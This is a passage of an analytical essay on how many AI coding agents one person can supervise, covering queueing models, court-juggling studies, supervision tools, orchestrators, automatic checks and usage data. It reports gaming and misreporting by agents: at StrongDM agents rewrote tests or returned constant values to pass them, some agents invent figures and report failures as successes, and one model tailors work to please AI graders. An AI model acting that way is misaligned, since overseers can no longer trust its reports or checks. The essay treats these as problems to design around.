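so each share is 2.5/k times the one before it. Starting from a weight of 1 for no agents running, the others are 2.5, 3.125 and 2.604, and the total is 9.229. All three agents are running 2.604/9.229, or 28%, of the time, and only then does she have nothing to handle. She is busy for the other 72%, and at two hours per task she finishes 0.36 tasks an hour.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sessions, following the university lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem*. The last column also assumes that each additional session she has open adds six minutes of handling per task, which the basic model leaves out.

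| Open sessions | Finished tasks per hour | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait per task, in hours | Finished tasks per hour with the extra six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 29% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 53% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 72% | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 85% | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 93% | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 97% | 5.3 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.50 | over 99% | 9.0 | 0.37 |

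Working alone, she would finish 0.25 tasks an hour. With agents, she can finish at most 0.50 an hour, however many she runs, because each task takes two hours of her time. If every run took exactly five hours and every review exactly two, she could stagger them perfectly. Each session would then add a seventh of a task per hour until output reached the ceiling at 3.5 sessions, which is also the fan-out figure. With irregular times, several agents sometimes need her at once and sometimes none does, so four sessions give only 0.43 tasks an hour. The fifth and sixth sessions still add a little, but with six, a task spends longer waiting for her than the agent spent working on it. Superset describes this situation, though its agents may have quite different running times.

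All this assumes that she does nothing else while the agents run. If she works on her own tasks whenever no agent needs her, and can pause and resume them without loss, her total is 0.32 tasks an hour with one agent, 0.43 with three and 0.49 with six. The sixth agent then adds only about 0.01. Much of the apparent gain from extra sessions therefore comes from filling time when she would otherwise be idle, and someone with plenty of her own work has less reason to open them.

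The model also shows that Danjou's claim that faster agents don't help holds only for people who are already at their limit. If agents take 2.5 hours instead of five, output rises by only 3% with six sessions, but by 26% with three, because people running three sessions still spend part of the day waiting.

The lecture notes show that variation in handling time affects output, while variation in running time does not, as long as the average running time stays the same. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of a team that can do tasks by hand or with AI, gives a reason to expect handling time to vary a lot, because most AI-assisted tasks need only a quick review while a few come back later as long corrections. The average wait across the whole workflow can then rise even though the average human time per task falls.

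The reason is that a very long job delays everything behind it. When tasks arrive at random, the average wait depends on the average square of the handling time, which a few long jobs can dominate. Suppose a task arrives every ten hours on average and each takes four hours by hand. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is 1.3 hours. Now suppose that with AI nine tasks in ten take half an hour and the tenth takes twenty hours. The average handling time falls to 2.45 hours, but the average wait doubles to 2.7. When the queue is longer, each careful review also holds up more tasks, and people under that pressure may well review less.

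Sharing the queue helps. In one example from the lecture notes, ten mechanics look after sixty machines, each of which runs for two days and then needs half a day of repair. The factory makes 35.3 parts a day if each mechanic has six machines of his own, and 39.7 if all ten share all sixty, out of a maximum of 40. A team that reviewed its agents' work from a common queue could gain in the same way if colleagues could take over a task without a long explanation.

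### When more open tasks mean less finished work

In the basic model, opening another session never lowers output. Osmani claims that it can, since he gets more usable work from three well-reviewed sessions than from six half-supervised ones. The last column of the table shows how this could happen. If each further session adds six minutes of handling to every task, output peaks near 0.40 at five sessions and falls to 0.37 at eight. By then each task takes 2.7 hours of handling, and the person has no idle time left to absorb the increase.

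The six minutes is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect some added time of this kind. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do and telling it so. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and so does working out the situation, which they consider probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. In one of Olsen and Wood's trials, people kept 1.6 fast bouncing robots moving, or 4.4 slow ones, and the effort per interaction was 40% higher with the slow ones. That is an increase of about 14% for each extra robot, compared with the 5% that six minutes adds to two hours. The simplest robots didn't follow this pattern, so the trial supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

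The order in which a person works can also reduce output. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) begins with a worker who has two projects of ten days each. If she alternates between them daily, she finishes them on days 19 and 20, an average of 19.5 days. If she completes one before starting the other, she finishes the first nine days sooner, on day 10, and the second still on day 20, which lowers the average to 15 days.

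In this example juggling delays work without reducing the total. The full model has new projects arriving faster than the worker can complete them, and there the total falls as well. She opens projects at a rate ν and divides her effort η equally among all that are open, and each project takes X steps. The most she could finish is η/X. If she opens projects faster than that, the rate ω at which she finishes them satisfies

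ωX/η − log ω = νX/η − log ν,

where ω is the solution below ν. Take someone who could finish ten projects a month. If she opens ten, she finishes ten. If she opens twelve, the equation gives about eight, and if she opens twenty, about four. She works just as hard in every case, but more and more of her effort goes into a growing stock of half-finished projects.

Coviello and colleagues compared the equation with the records of 21 judges at the labor court in Milan. Between 2000 and 2005, the average judge's open cases rose from about 150 to more than 300, and cases took increasingly long to complete. The equation fitted the data almost perfectly. Part of that fit is built in, because the same measure of effort and case difficulty appears on both sides of the equation, but simpler equations with the same inputs fitted worse. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015), in *The Inefficiency of Worker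 Time Use*, provide stronger evidence that juggling trials slows judges down. The judges all received the same workload, and those who worked on more trials at once took longer to get through it. They estimated that 1% more juggling lengthened cases by about 2%.

An experiment in Rome went further. In *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016) persuaded six appeal judges to schedule all of a case's expected hearings at the outset, instead of sending the case to the back of the calendar after each one. The six judges' cases took 12% less time than those of 44 colleagues who kept the old system, and parties appealed their decisions 3.8% less often. One likely reason is that the judges remembered each case better, because the new schedule cut the gap between hearings from about nine months, during which a judge might see 500 other cases,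 to six weeks. The six judges all sat in one section of the court, so differences between sections may account for some of the effect.

Unlike a court case, which makes little progress between hearings, an agent keeps working on its own, so it helps to have several sessions open. The harm comes from opening more than one can finish and giving each a little attention in turn, for example by half-reading one result, answering another agent's question and then starting a third task. Someone who finishes reviewing each result, and starts a new task only when an old one is done, avoids the loss that Coviello and colleagues describe. Osmani's advice to limit the number of agents to what one can review amounts to the same rule. Even the Rome judges kept six weeks' worth of cases open, because lawyers needed six weeks between hearings and the judges would otherwise have sat idle.

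Bray and colleagues also worked out that finishing the oldest case first is best when a case becomes more likely to end with each hearing. This was true in Rome, where 29% of first hearings closed the case and 45% of third hearings did. In their model, the judge should instead turn to cases that have had less work if the chance of finishing falls with each attempt and the judge forgets nothing in between. An agent that has failed three times in the same way is also less likely to finish with each attempt, so a person who always returns to the session closest to completion will sometimes spend her day on one that will never finish.

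### How many workers a manager can help

An economic theory of why organizations have managers implies the same kind of limit. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies, workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable solver. If workers pass on a share q of their problems, and each of those problems takes the solver c hours, she can support workers who attempt a total of 1/(qc) problems an hour. The number of workers she can support is her span of control.

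*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this theory. In the case relevant here, AI agents are the workers and a person is the solver. In the running example, half of the tasks fail and each failure takes three hours to repair, so the formula gives 1/(0.5 × 3), or 0.67 tasks an hour. The queue model's ceiling is lower, at 0.50, because it includes the half-hour of briefing and checking, which Garicano's solver doesn't spend on problems that workers solve themselves.

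Garicano's solver spends no time on successful tasks because his workers know when they are stuck. Agents often fail without reporting it, as with the one that invented figures for bills it couldn't read, so the person has to check the successes too. Her limit becomes 1/(s + qc), where s is still the time for briefing and checking. Including s matters more as agents improve. If failures fell from half of all tasks to a tenth, Garicano's formula would allow 3.3 tasks an hour, but including the half-hour for briefing and checking would reduce that to 1.25. If agents never failed, his formula would set no limit, but she could still handle only two tasks an hour. An agent that reliably detected its own failures could therefore be worth more to a supervisor than one that failed somewhat less often.

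Replacing human workers with agents also changes what is scarce. A firm with human workers has to pay for their time as well as the solver's. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a paper on AI and labor income, treats plentiful computing power as the normal case, so human time limits the number of hierarchies. In the standard version of the theory, a hierarchy is worthwhile only if handling a referral takes the solver less time than attempting a new problem herself. *The Turing Valley* drops the assumption that referrals are quicker and finds another kind of gain. Even if a referral takes as long as a new problem, so that the solver handles no more problems than before, the agents can change which problems reach her, and she may then spend her time on those she is better at than they are.

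Improving workers doesn't always let each manager supervise more of them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as automation of the workers' jobs improves, a firm's best span of control, or number of workers per manager, can first fall and then rise. Danjou's complaint suggests one way this might happen. Workers who solve problems faster also reach the hard ones sooner, and each worker takes up more of the manager's time until they can solve many more of the hard problems themselves.

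### What the limits have in common

The reply to all these arguments is that each limit depends on handling time, which can fall. If handling time in the example fell from two hours to one, fan-out would rise from 3.5 to 6 and the ceiling from 0.5 tasks an hour to one. A person who finishes tasks faster could also juggle more of them before they pile up. Even supporters of this position agree that handling time can fall. Osmani wants agents to prove the routine parts of their work with tests and screenshots, and Danjou wants summaries that he can judge in ten seconds.

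Danjou also suggests lengthening the time that agents can work alone. That raises fan-out, but it increases finished work only if the person had idle time to fill or if the longer runs produce more for the same amount of handling. An agent that runs for two days and then needs two hours of review still takes two hours of the person's time, so it has to produce a bigger piece of work than an agent that ran for five hours.

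Superset said it wanted each employee to manage 100 agents by the end of 2026, mainly by cutting the human time that each interaction takes. By the fan-out formula, a person keeping 100 agents busy on five-hour runs has three minutes per task to write the brief, answer questions, check the result and make any repairs. That is enough time to read a summary of five hours' work but hardly enough to examine the work itself, so nearly all the checking would have to happen before the work reached the person.

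## The case that the limit can be raised

Three minutes per task is far too little for everything a supervisor does now, but people who think the limit can be raised argue that much of this work doesn't need a person. Supervisors spend time finding out which agent is stuck, remembering what it was doing, carrying messages between sessions and catching mistakes that a program could have caught. On this view, better tools and working methods can reduce the attention each task needs.

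How much a remedy helps depends on which part of handling time it reduces. In the running example, a person spends two hours handling each task. An hour and a half goes to repair and the other half hour to briefing and checking, say twelve minutes to write the brief and eighteen to read the result. A better display of what the agents are doing leaves most of the repair time unchanged, but agents that corrected their own failures could remove nearly all of it.

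### Tools for keeping track of agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a supervision tool in *ParallelPilot*, a study from Microsoft Research and Columbia University. They first interviewed 14 developers and researchers, half of them PhD interns, who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Participants spent about 45% of their coding time in parallel sessions, which they opened mostly to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden, and one had lost more time reconciling overlapping changes than parallel work had saved.

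The researchers grouped the ways people coped into five practices. Planning means breaking the work into pieces and preparing the background each agent needs. Isolating means keeping agents from interfering with each other, which 11 of the 14 did by dividing up the code or the tasks. Logging means writing down instructions and decisions, because people forgot them. One developer could neither remember nor find what they had asked for in another window. Observing means arranging the screen so that every session is visible at a glance. Triaging means working out which session needs attention now. People most often missed agents' questions and errors, which needed the quickest response.

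ParallelPilot adds support for these practices to ordinary coding tools. Its planner reads the tickets and the code, identifies where two tasks would change the same file or one depends on the other, and proposes an order. A logger keeps a full record and shorter summaries of each session. A dashboard shows one card per task, which turns yellow when the agent needs an answer and green when it reports that it has finished.

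Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents, tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small apps, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per app to finish six tickets. Some tickets changed the same file or depended on each other, so starting them all at once could cause trouble. Without the tool, the developers could still open several sessions and ask GitHub's Copilot to help them plan.

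| Average per developer, unless stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
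| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31, not a significant change |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13, not a significant change |

Developers finished tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot. The gain was smaller for those who completed all six tickets both with and without it. They took 22% less time, which means they finished 28% more tickets per minute. The tool therefore seems to have helped most where developers had been struggling.

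Some of the improvement may also come from advice rather than software. Before using ParallelPilot, the developers watched a five-minute video that explained both the tool and the five practices. Of the eight who used the tool first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared files.

A more serious limitation is that nobody had to review code or merge changes. The researchers confirmed that the finished tickets matched real changes in the code, but they didn't measure how well developers verified the work. The experiment therefore left out most of the checking that handling time normally includes. The 20-minute blocks were also too short to test how well people pick up a session they last looked at the day before.

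The results for control suggest that checking would have improved less. Developers noticed sooner that an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly better at correcting it. Nine saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the interviews suggest a reason for the result. Some developers had kept up their knowledge of the code by switching between windows and working out how far each agent had got. One said that with a summary to rely on, they were "not thinking as hard." A tool like this therefore reduces the time people spend choosing what to look at and the time an agent stays stuck unnoticed, but people still have to read the agents' work themselves, and the tool may make that harder.

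### Orchestrators

With a dashboard, the person still deals with every session. An orchestrator takes over that job and passes on only what needs a decision.

Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes how he runs his Mac software company as its only employee, using AI agents that manage other agents. He used to keep several sessions going and coordinate them himself, copying bug reports from a customer support session into a coding session and trying to remember which agent was changing what. In late August 2026 he began giving each project an orchestrator that does no building itself. It assigns each bug fix or feature to an "owner," an agent with its own copy of the code, and a fresh agent reviews the result. Another orchestrator oversees the project orchestrators, follows up on stalled work, and sends him a digest every morning.

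One of his apps, Backdrop, had 363 commits (saved sets of changes) from January to early September. In two weeks from the end of September it had 2,028, and he merged 478 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Another app, Sensei, merged 662 pull requests in five days. Commits exaggerate the difference, because he used to work for a day or more before making one. The pull requests are better evidence of how closely he could have supervised the work. Even if he had spent ten hours a day on nothing but Sensei, he would have had less than five minutes for each. Agents must therefore have done most of the reviewing, though he still describes himself as the bottleneck.

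The quality of the model seems to have mattered as much as the setup. Groth used OpenAI's Codex for the first month and often had to go into the individual sessions himself. He then moved the same setup to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and found that the new model followed up with the other agents and brought him the right questions. He had also had a month's practice by then, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model.

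A team at Amazon Web Services works in a similar way. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for the company's coding product Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that one engineer may have as many as 50 agents running. Some plan, review or fix other agents' work, so the 50 agents are not working on 50 separate tasks. Her engineers put much of their effort into dividing the work beforehand and writing down shared conventions. Otherwise, an agent tends to produce something that suits its own task but causes problems for everyone else.

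Kam's team also examines changes more closely when they would be harder to undo. It can release an optional add-on quickly, but it takes more care over changes to how Kiro remembers things, because users come to depend on that. Sorting tasks this way reduces the attention people need to give them, even if the agents get no better. If four tasks in five need a five-minute review and the fifth needs an hour, the average is 16 minutes.

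Both accounts come from practitioners, and Kam's employer sells the product she describes. Neither compares the new arrangement with the same people doing the same tasks another way.

An orchestrator saves more handling time by settling some of the agents' questions itself than by collecting them in one place, since a person who receives fifty questions in a single session still has to answer all fifty. Suppose that in the example it got other agents to repair two-thirds of the failures. The person's repair time would fall from ninety minutes per task to thirty, and she could finish up to twice as many tasks. To do that, the orchestrator has to know which attempts failed. If it accepts an agent's mistaken report without checking it, it passes the mistake on to the person in a tidier form.

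### Automatic checks

Programs can find some mistakes without anyone reading the work. A test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A type checker confirms that each part of a program is given the right kind of data, for example that a function written for dates is never given a price. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a person who trusts the checker needs to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

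Checks like these save reading time, and they also let an agent detect a failed attempt and try again without involving the person. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and that one brief serves for all attempts.

| How the person handles a task | Her time per finished task | Most tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| She repairs every failure herself | 120 minutes | 0.5 |
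| She reads every attempt and sends failures back | 48 minutes | 1.25 |
| The agent retries until a perfect automatic check passes, then she reads the result | 30 minutes | 2 |
| She accepts whatever passes the check | 12 minutes | 5 |

If the agent runs the check itself, failed attempts use money and running time but none of her attention. Even an agent that succeeds one time in ten would need only half an hour of her time per task. Without the automatic check, she would have to read ten attempts on average, which would take three hours.

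The calculation changes if the check sometimes passes bad work. Let f be the probability that a wrong attempt passes, and suppose that right attempts always do. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f],

where p is again the chance that an attempt is right. If p is 50% and f is 10%, about 9% of accepted results are wrong. If the agent is right only one time in ten, the figure rises to 47%, because it makes nine wrong attempts for every right one and each might slip through. Repeated retries are therefore riskiest on the hard tasks where they would save the most time.

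At an error rate of 9%, skipping the final reading saves eighteen minutes per task but lets through a bad result in about one task in eleven. Skipping it loses time overall if an undetected error takes more than about 3.3 hours to fix.

A program rewritten in another language is unusually easy to check automatically, because the old program provides the right answer for almost any input. Programmers have long regarded such rewrites as a mistake. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes a famous warning against them from 2000, then lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and other companies.

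*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a project. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Agents rewrote it in Rust, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they also worked on the Rust version. On Linux, they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons.

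Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents shared one copy of the code and within two minutes were undoing each other's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Two agents reviewed each translated file. They saw the changes but not the translating agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

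Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and adjusting the instructions, but he can't have read all the code. The rewrite added just over a million lines. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so reading it all once would take 53 to 105 eight-hour days. If Sumner worked ten hours a day, he had about four and a half minutes per file for everything he did. That is close to the three minutes per task implied by Superset's target, though translating one file is a much smaller job than the five-hour tasks in the example.

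The tests missed 19 regressions that Sumner knows of, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has since fixed them all. One feature worked in debug builds but failed for users because a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of released software. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

Few people could have repeated the project at the time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Willison (2026) calls the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering," which suggests that a one-line prompt would not reproduce it.

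GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. It replaced the software piece by piece with more than 800,000 lines of Rust over about 14.5 weeks while it kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The company divided the work into 128 pull requests and used automatic tests and human review. In the company's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

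Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. But 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks is about 11,000 per working day. Reading them at 20 to 40 lines a minute would have taken one person roughly five to nine hours a day. Either human review took up a large part of somebody's job, or much of the code got no human review.

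Most new work has no old version to compare it with. A developer can write tests for a feature that doesn't exist yet, but she first has to decide what it should do in each case, and that takes some of the time the tests were supposed to save.

### Software that nobody reads

StrongDM, which makes security software, set out to build new programs under the rule that people must not write or review the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the method, which McCarthy and two colleagues developed from July 2025. People describe what they want, and agents write the code and test it until it behaves as described.

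The agents soon found ways around the tests. A function that always returns "true" will pass a test that expects only that answer, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and kept many of them outside the code. A model estimates what fraction of the trial runs would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs.

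This removes code reading from handling time and leaves people to write the descriptions and scenarios. Hiding the scenarios from agents also makes the checks harder to cheat, since an agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. However, a scenario can only catch the kinds of faults it tests for. If nobody writes a scenario in which a manager leaves the company, a program that fails to revoke the manager's access will pass.

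Willison (2026) was impressed by a demonstration he saw in October 2025, but in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. In a later talk, he called the rule against reading code "wildly irresponsible," and added that it deserved attention because a security company was willing to follow it. McCarthy provides no figures on defects, so his account shows that a team can work this way but gives little idea of how reliable the software is.

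Willison also questions the price. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month, compared with $200 for his own subscription. He finds the approach far less interesting at the higher price because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it.

### Longer runs and clearer briefs

In March 2026 Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, limited himself to two agents. They kept needing clarifications, approvals and corrections, and he could not manage a third. Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, reports that eleven weeks later he sometimes had a dozen sessions and felt less harried than with two.

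One reason was that agents could by then carry a whole task from a stated goal to a finished change. Duthu thinks this alone would have let him run three or four. He had also been treating two demands on his attention as one. He had to watch the agents, and he had to find the right session again days later, when a colleague's comments arrived and he wanted the agent that had already worked on the code. A status display reduced the watching, and he made sessions easier to find by naming them clearly and keeping them open until the change was in use.

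He went from two sessions to a dozen, but the number he can supervise at any moment did not grow as much. Many of his sessions are finished and waiting for colleagues, and these need almost none of his attention. More than two rarely need him within the same five minutes, and handling two at once is as demanding as before. In terms of fan-out, his agents' neglect time grew greatly, while a single interruption still demands about as much of him.

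Over three weeks he closed about thirty small chores that had never been urgent enough to do by hand. Most of the straightforward ones needed little from him, and a handful needed a second pass. When a task is vague, he works out a plan with the agent before it writes any code. He spends longer on the brief in the hope of saving more time on checking and repair. A careful brief is most worthwhile when it serves many similar tasks. Sumner spent three hours on his translation guide, or about seven seconds for each of the 1,448 files.

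Agents can also handle their questions better. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask a question and, while it waits, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the person doesn't reply, the agent makes a sensible assumption on minor points but waits on consequential ones. Whether it should ask depends on how long a mistake would take to fix. If answering takes three minutes and undoing a wrong assumption takes an hour, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above 5%. The danger is that the agent mistakes a consequential decision for a minor one and doesn't wait for an answer, which may leave the person with a long repair.

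Duthu admits that code review got worse. His colleagues had to read many more changes, so he had reduced his own effort partly by adding to theirs. He thinks the team is faster overall, but he isn't certain. To protect the reviewers, his team now has agents examine each change first, including some that don't know how the author arrived at it. For simple changes, the team is moving toward having people check that the change meets the ticket's requirements and trust the rest. Duthu says it is "still an assumption" that the reviewing agents catch what a careful person would.

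### When one AI checks another

If agents do most of the checking, the person has to trust the agents that check the work instead of the agents that produced it. This may be no improvement, because both often run on the same model. Suppose again that half of all attempts are wrong and that a reviewing agent misses 10% of the bad ones, so 9% of accepted results are wrong. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut this to 1% if its misses were independent of the first's. If it missed exactly the same errors, the figure would stay at 9%, however many such reviewers were added.

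Starting a reviewer afresh, as Duthu and Sumner do, keeps the author's reasoning from influencing it but doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Another problem arises when an agent learns what its reviewer rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A reviewer that catches 90% of honest mistakes could catch far fewer of those that remain after an agent has tailored its work to win the reviewer's approval.

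Research proposals are a hard test for AI reviewers, because nobody can run a proposal to see whether it works. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each set individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The authors kept only judgments the researchers felt strongly about and pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs with a fairly clear winner.

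The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose it 77% of the time. Almost all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at agentic tasks.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is only marginally better than guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. Still, someone who let a model with 60% accuracy choose between two agents' research plans would get the worse plan two times in five, and might not find out for months.

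The reviewers in the Bun project had an easier job. When one of them reported that a piece of code freed the same memory twice, someone could check that specific claim by examining or running the code. False alarms therefore wasted little effort, and most of the back-and-forth needed no person. How well models do on TASTE is weak evidence of how well they find bugs, and vice versa.

Supporters of automatic checking can also point out that people have some control over how easy their work is to check. Sumner chose Rust partly because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many memory errors that his team used to look for by hand. That leaves reviewers with less to check, though about 4% of the new code is in sections exempt from some of these checks.

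Research offers similar opportunities where researchers have already agreed on a measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measure these behaviors, so the agents could test each idea without waiting for a person's opinion. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The benchmarks served much the same purpose as Bun's tests and had the same weakness, since an agent may improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

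How far the limit rises depends on how much of a person's work has checks this good. Suppose 60% of her tasks have such checks and need only a twelve-minute brief, while the other 40% still take two hours each. She then spends an average of 55 minutes per task, so she can finish slightly more than twice as many tasks as before. Even if the checkable tasks took none of her time, she could finish only two and a half times as many as before.

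## How many agents people run and how much help each one needs

Most accounts of running many agents come from people unusually good at it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published data on how many agents people run and how often they step in, and METR studied the transcripts of seven of its own staff. The figures seem inconsistent largely because each source counts something different.

### Most users run one at a time

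The largest sample comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), which analyzed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They compared individual users on free or personal plans, organizational users on business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. For each person, they found the largest number of agents working at the same moment during the week before June 11, 2026. Two agents counted as simultaneous if they were working in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

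| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among users of Codex or ChatGPT | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex users who had two or more agents working at once that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions ("skills") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

More than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents working at once at some point each week. Outside OpenAI, most people who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at a time. Within OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more.

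These are shares of people who already use Codex. Among everyone with a business account who used either product, at most about 6% ran two agents at once that week (32.6% of 17.3%). For individual accounts, the figure is below 0.4%.

A weekly peak can also overstate how many agents a person usually runs, because someone who once asked a second agent a quick question while the first was busy counts as running two. But the data exclude any agents from other companies that people ran alongside Codex, as well as sessions in which the agent has finished and is waiting for its user. Counts of working agents should therefore be lower than the number of sessions people say they manage. In the running example, only 2.5 agents are working across 3.5 open sessions.

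OpenAI's staff differ from other users in several ways that could explain the gap. They have no usage limits, they receive training, and they share working methods. Johnston and colleagues treat the staff as a preview of what others may do once they have the same advantages. But many of the staff do work close to the systems the company is building, which may suit agents better than most office work does. Many users outside OpenAI were also new, since the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June.

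Skills may matter too, because they shorten the instructions people have to give an agent. A team can write down once how it wants a recurring report done instead of explaining it each time. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used skills, compared with less than a third of outside users.

The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These durations are a model's guesses based on the wording of requests from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. People apparently hand over a large piece of work and then send smaller corrections, each of which takes some of their attention.

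### Running time inside OpenAI

OpenAI's research organization includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. OpenAI says the group's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to the company's September report. Its November update put the October average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI.

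The figure of 5.7 equals the number of agents a researcher supervises only if the agents never run outside working hours. Those 5.7 agent-workdays are about 46 hours of running time, which two agents could supply by running almost around the clock. The August figure comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running nonstop.

Use also varies widely around the average. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. Those figures cover all staff, and researchers use agents more than most, but a few heavy users probably raise the average for researchers too.

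Running time also doesn't measure output. An agent that spends an hour on something nobody uses adds as much running time as one that spends an hour fixing a serious bug. A faster model can do the same work in less time, which lowers the total. The total also depends on the mix of work. Monitoring training runs was among the uses that had grown notably by August, and an agent can watch a run all night and find nothing wrong.

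Spending is an even less reliable guide. In mid-August the median researcher used $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in the recent trend. Spending roughly quadrupled while running time didn't quite double, so an hour of agent work seems to have become about twice as expensive, though this comparison is rough because it sets a median against an average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's reasons for the rise, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000.

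Agents' running time puts an upper limit on how much help they get per hour, because a researcher has only so many hours to give them. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day on 25 hours of agent work could give each of those hours about 19 minutes. With 46 hours of agent work, the maximum falls to between ten and eleven minutes. The running example assumes 24 minutes. Researchers also have meetings and work of their own, so the true averages must be lower than these maximums.

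The agents' needing little supervision is only one possible explanation. Much of their work may instead have received no human attention, or other agents may have supervised it. If the total includes subagents and they made up half of it, the October maximum for agents that researchers dealt with directly would double to about 21 minutes.

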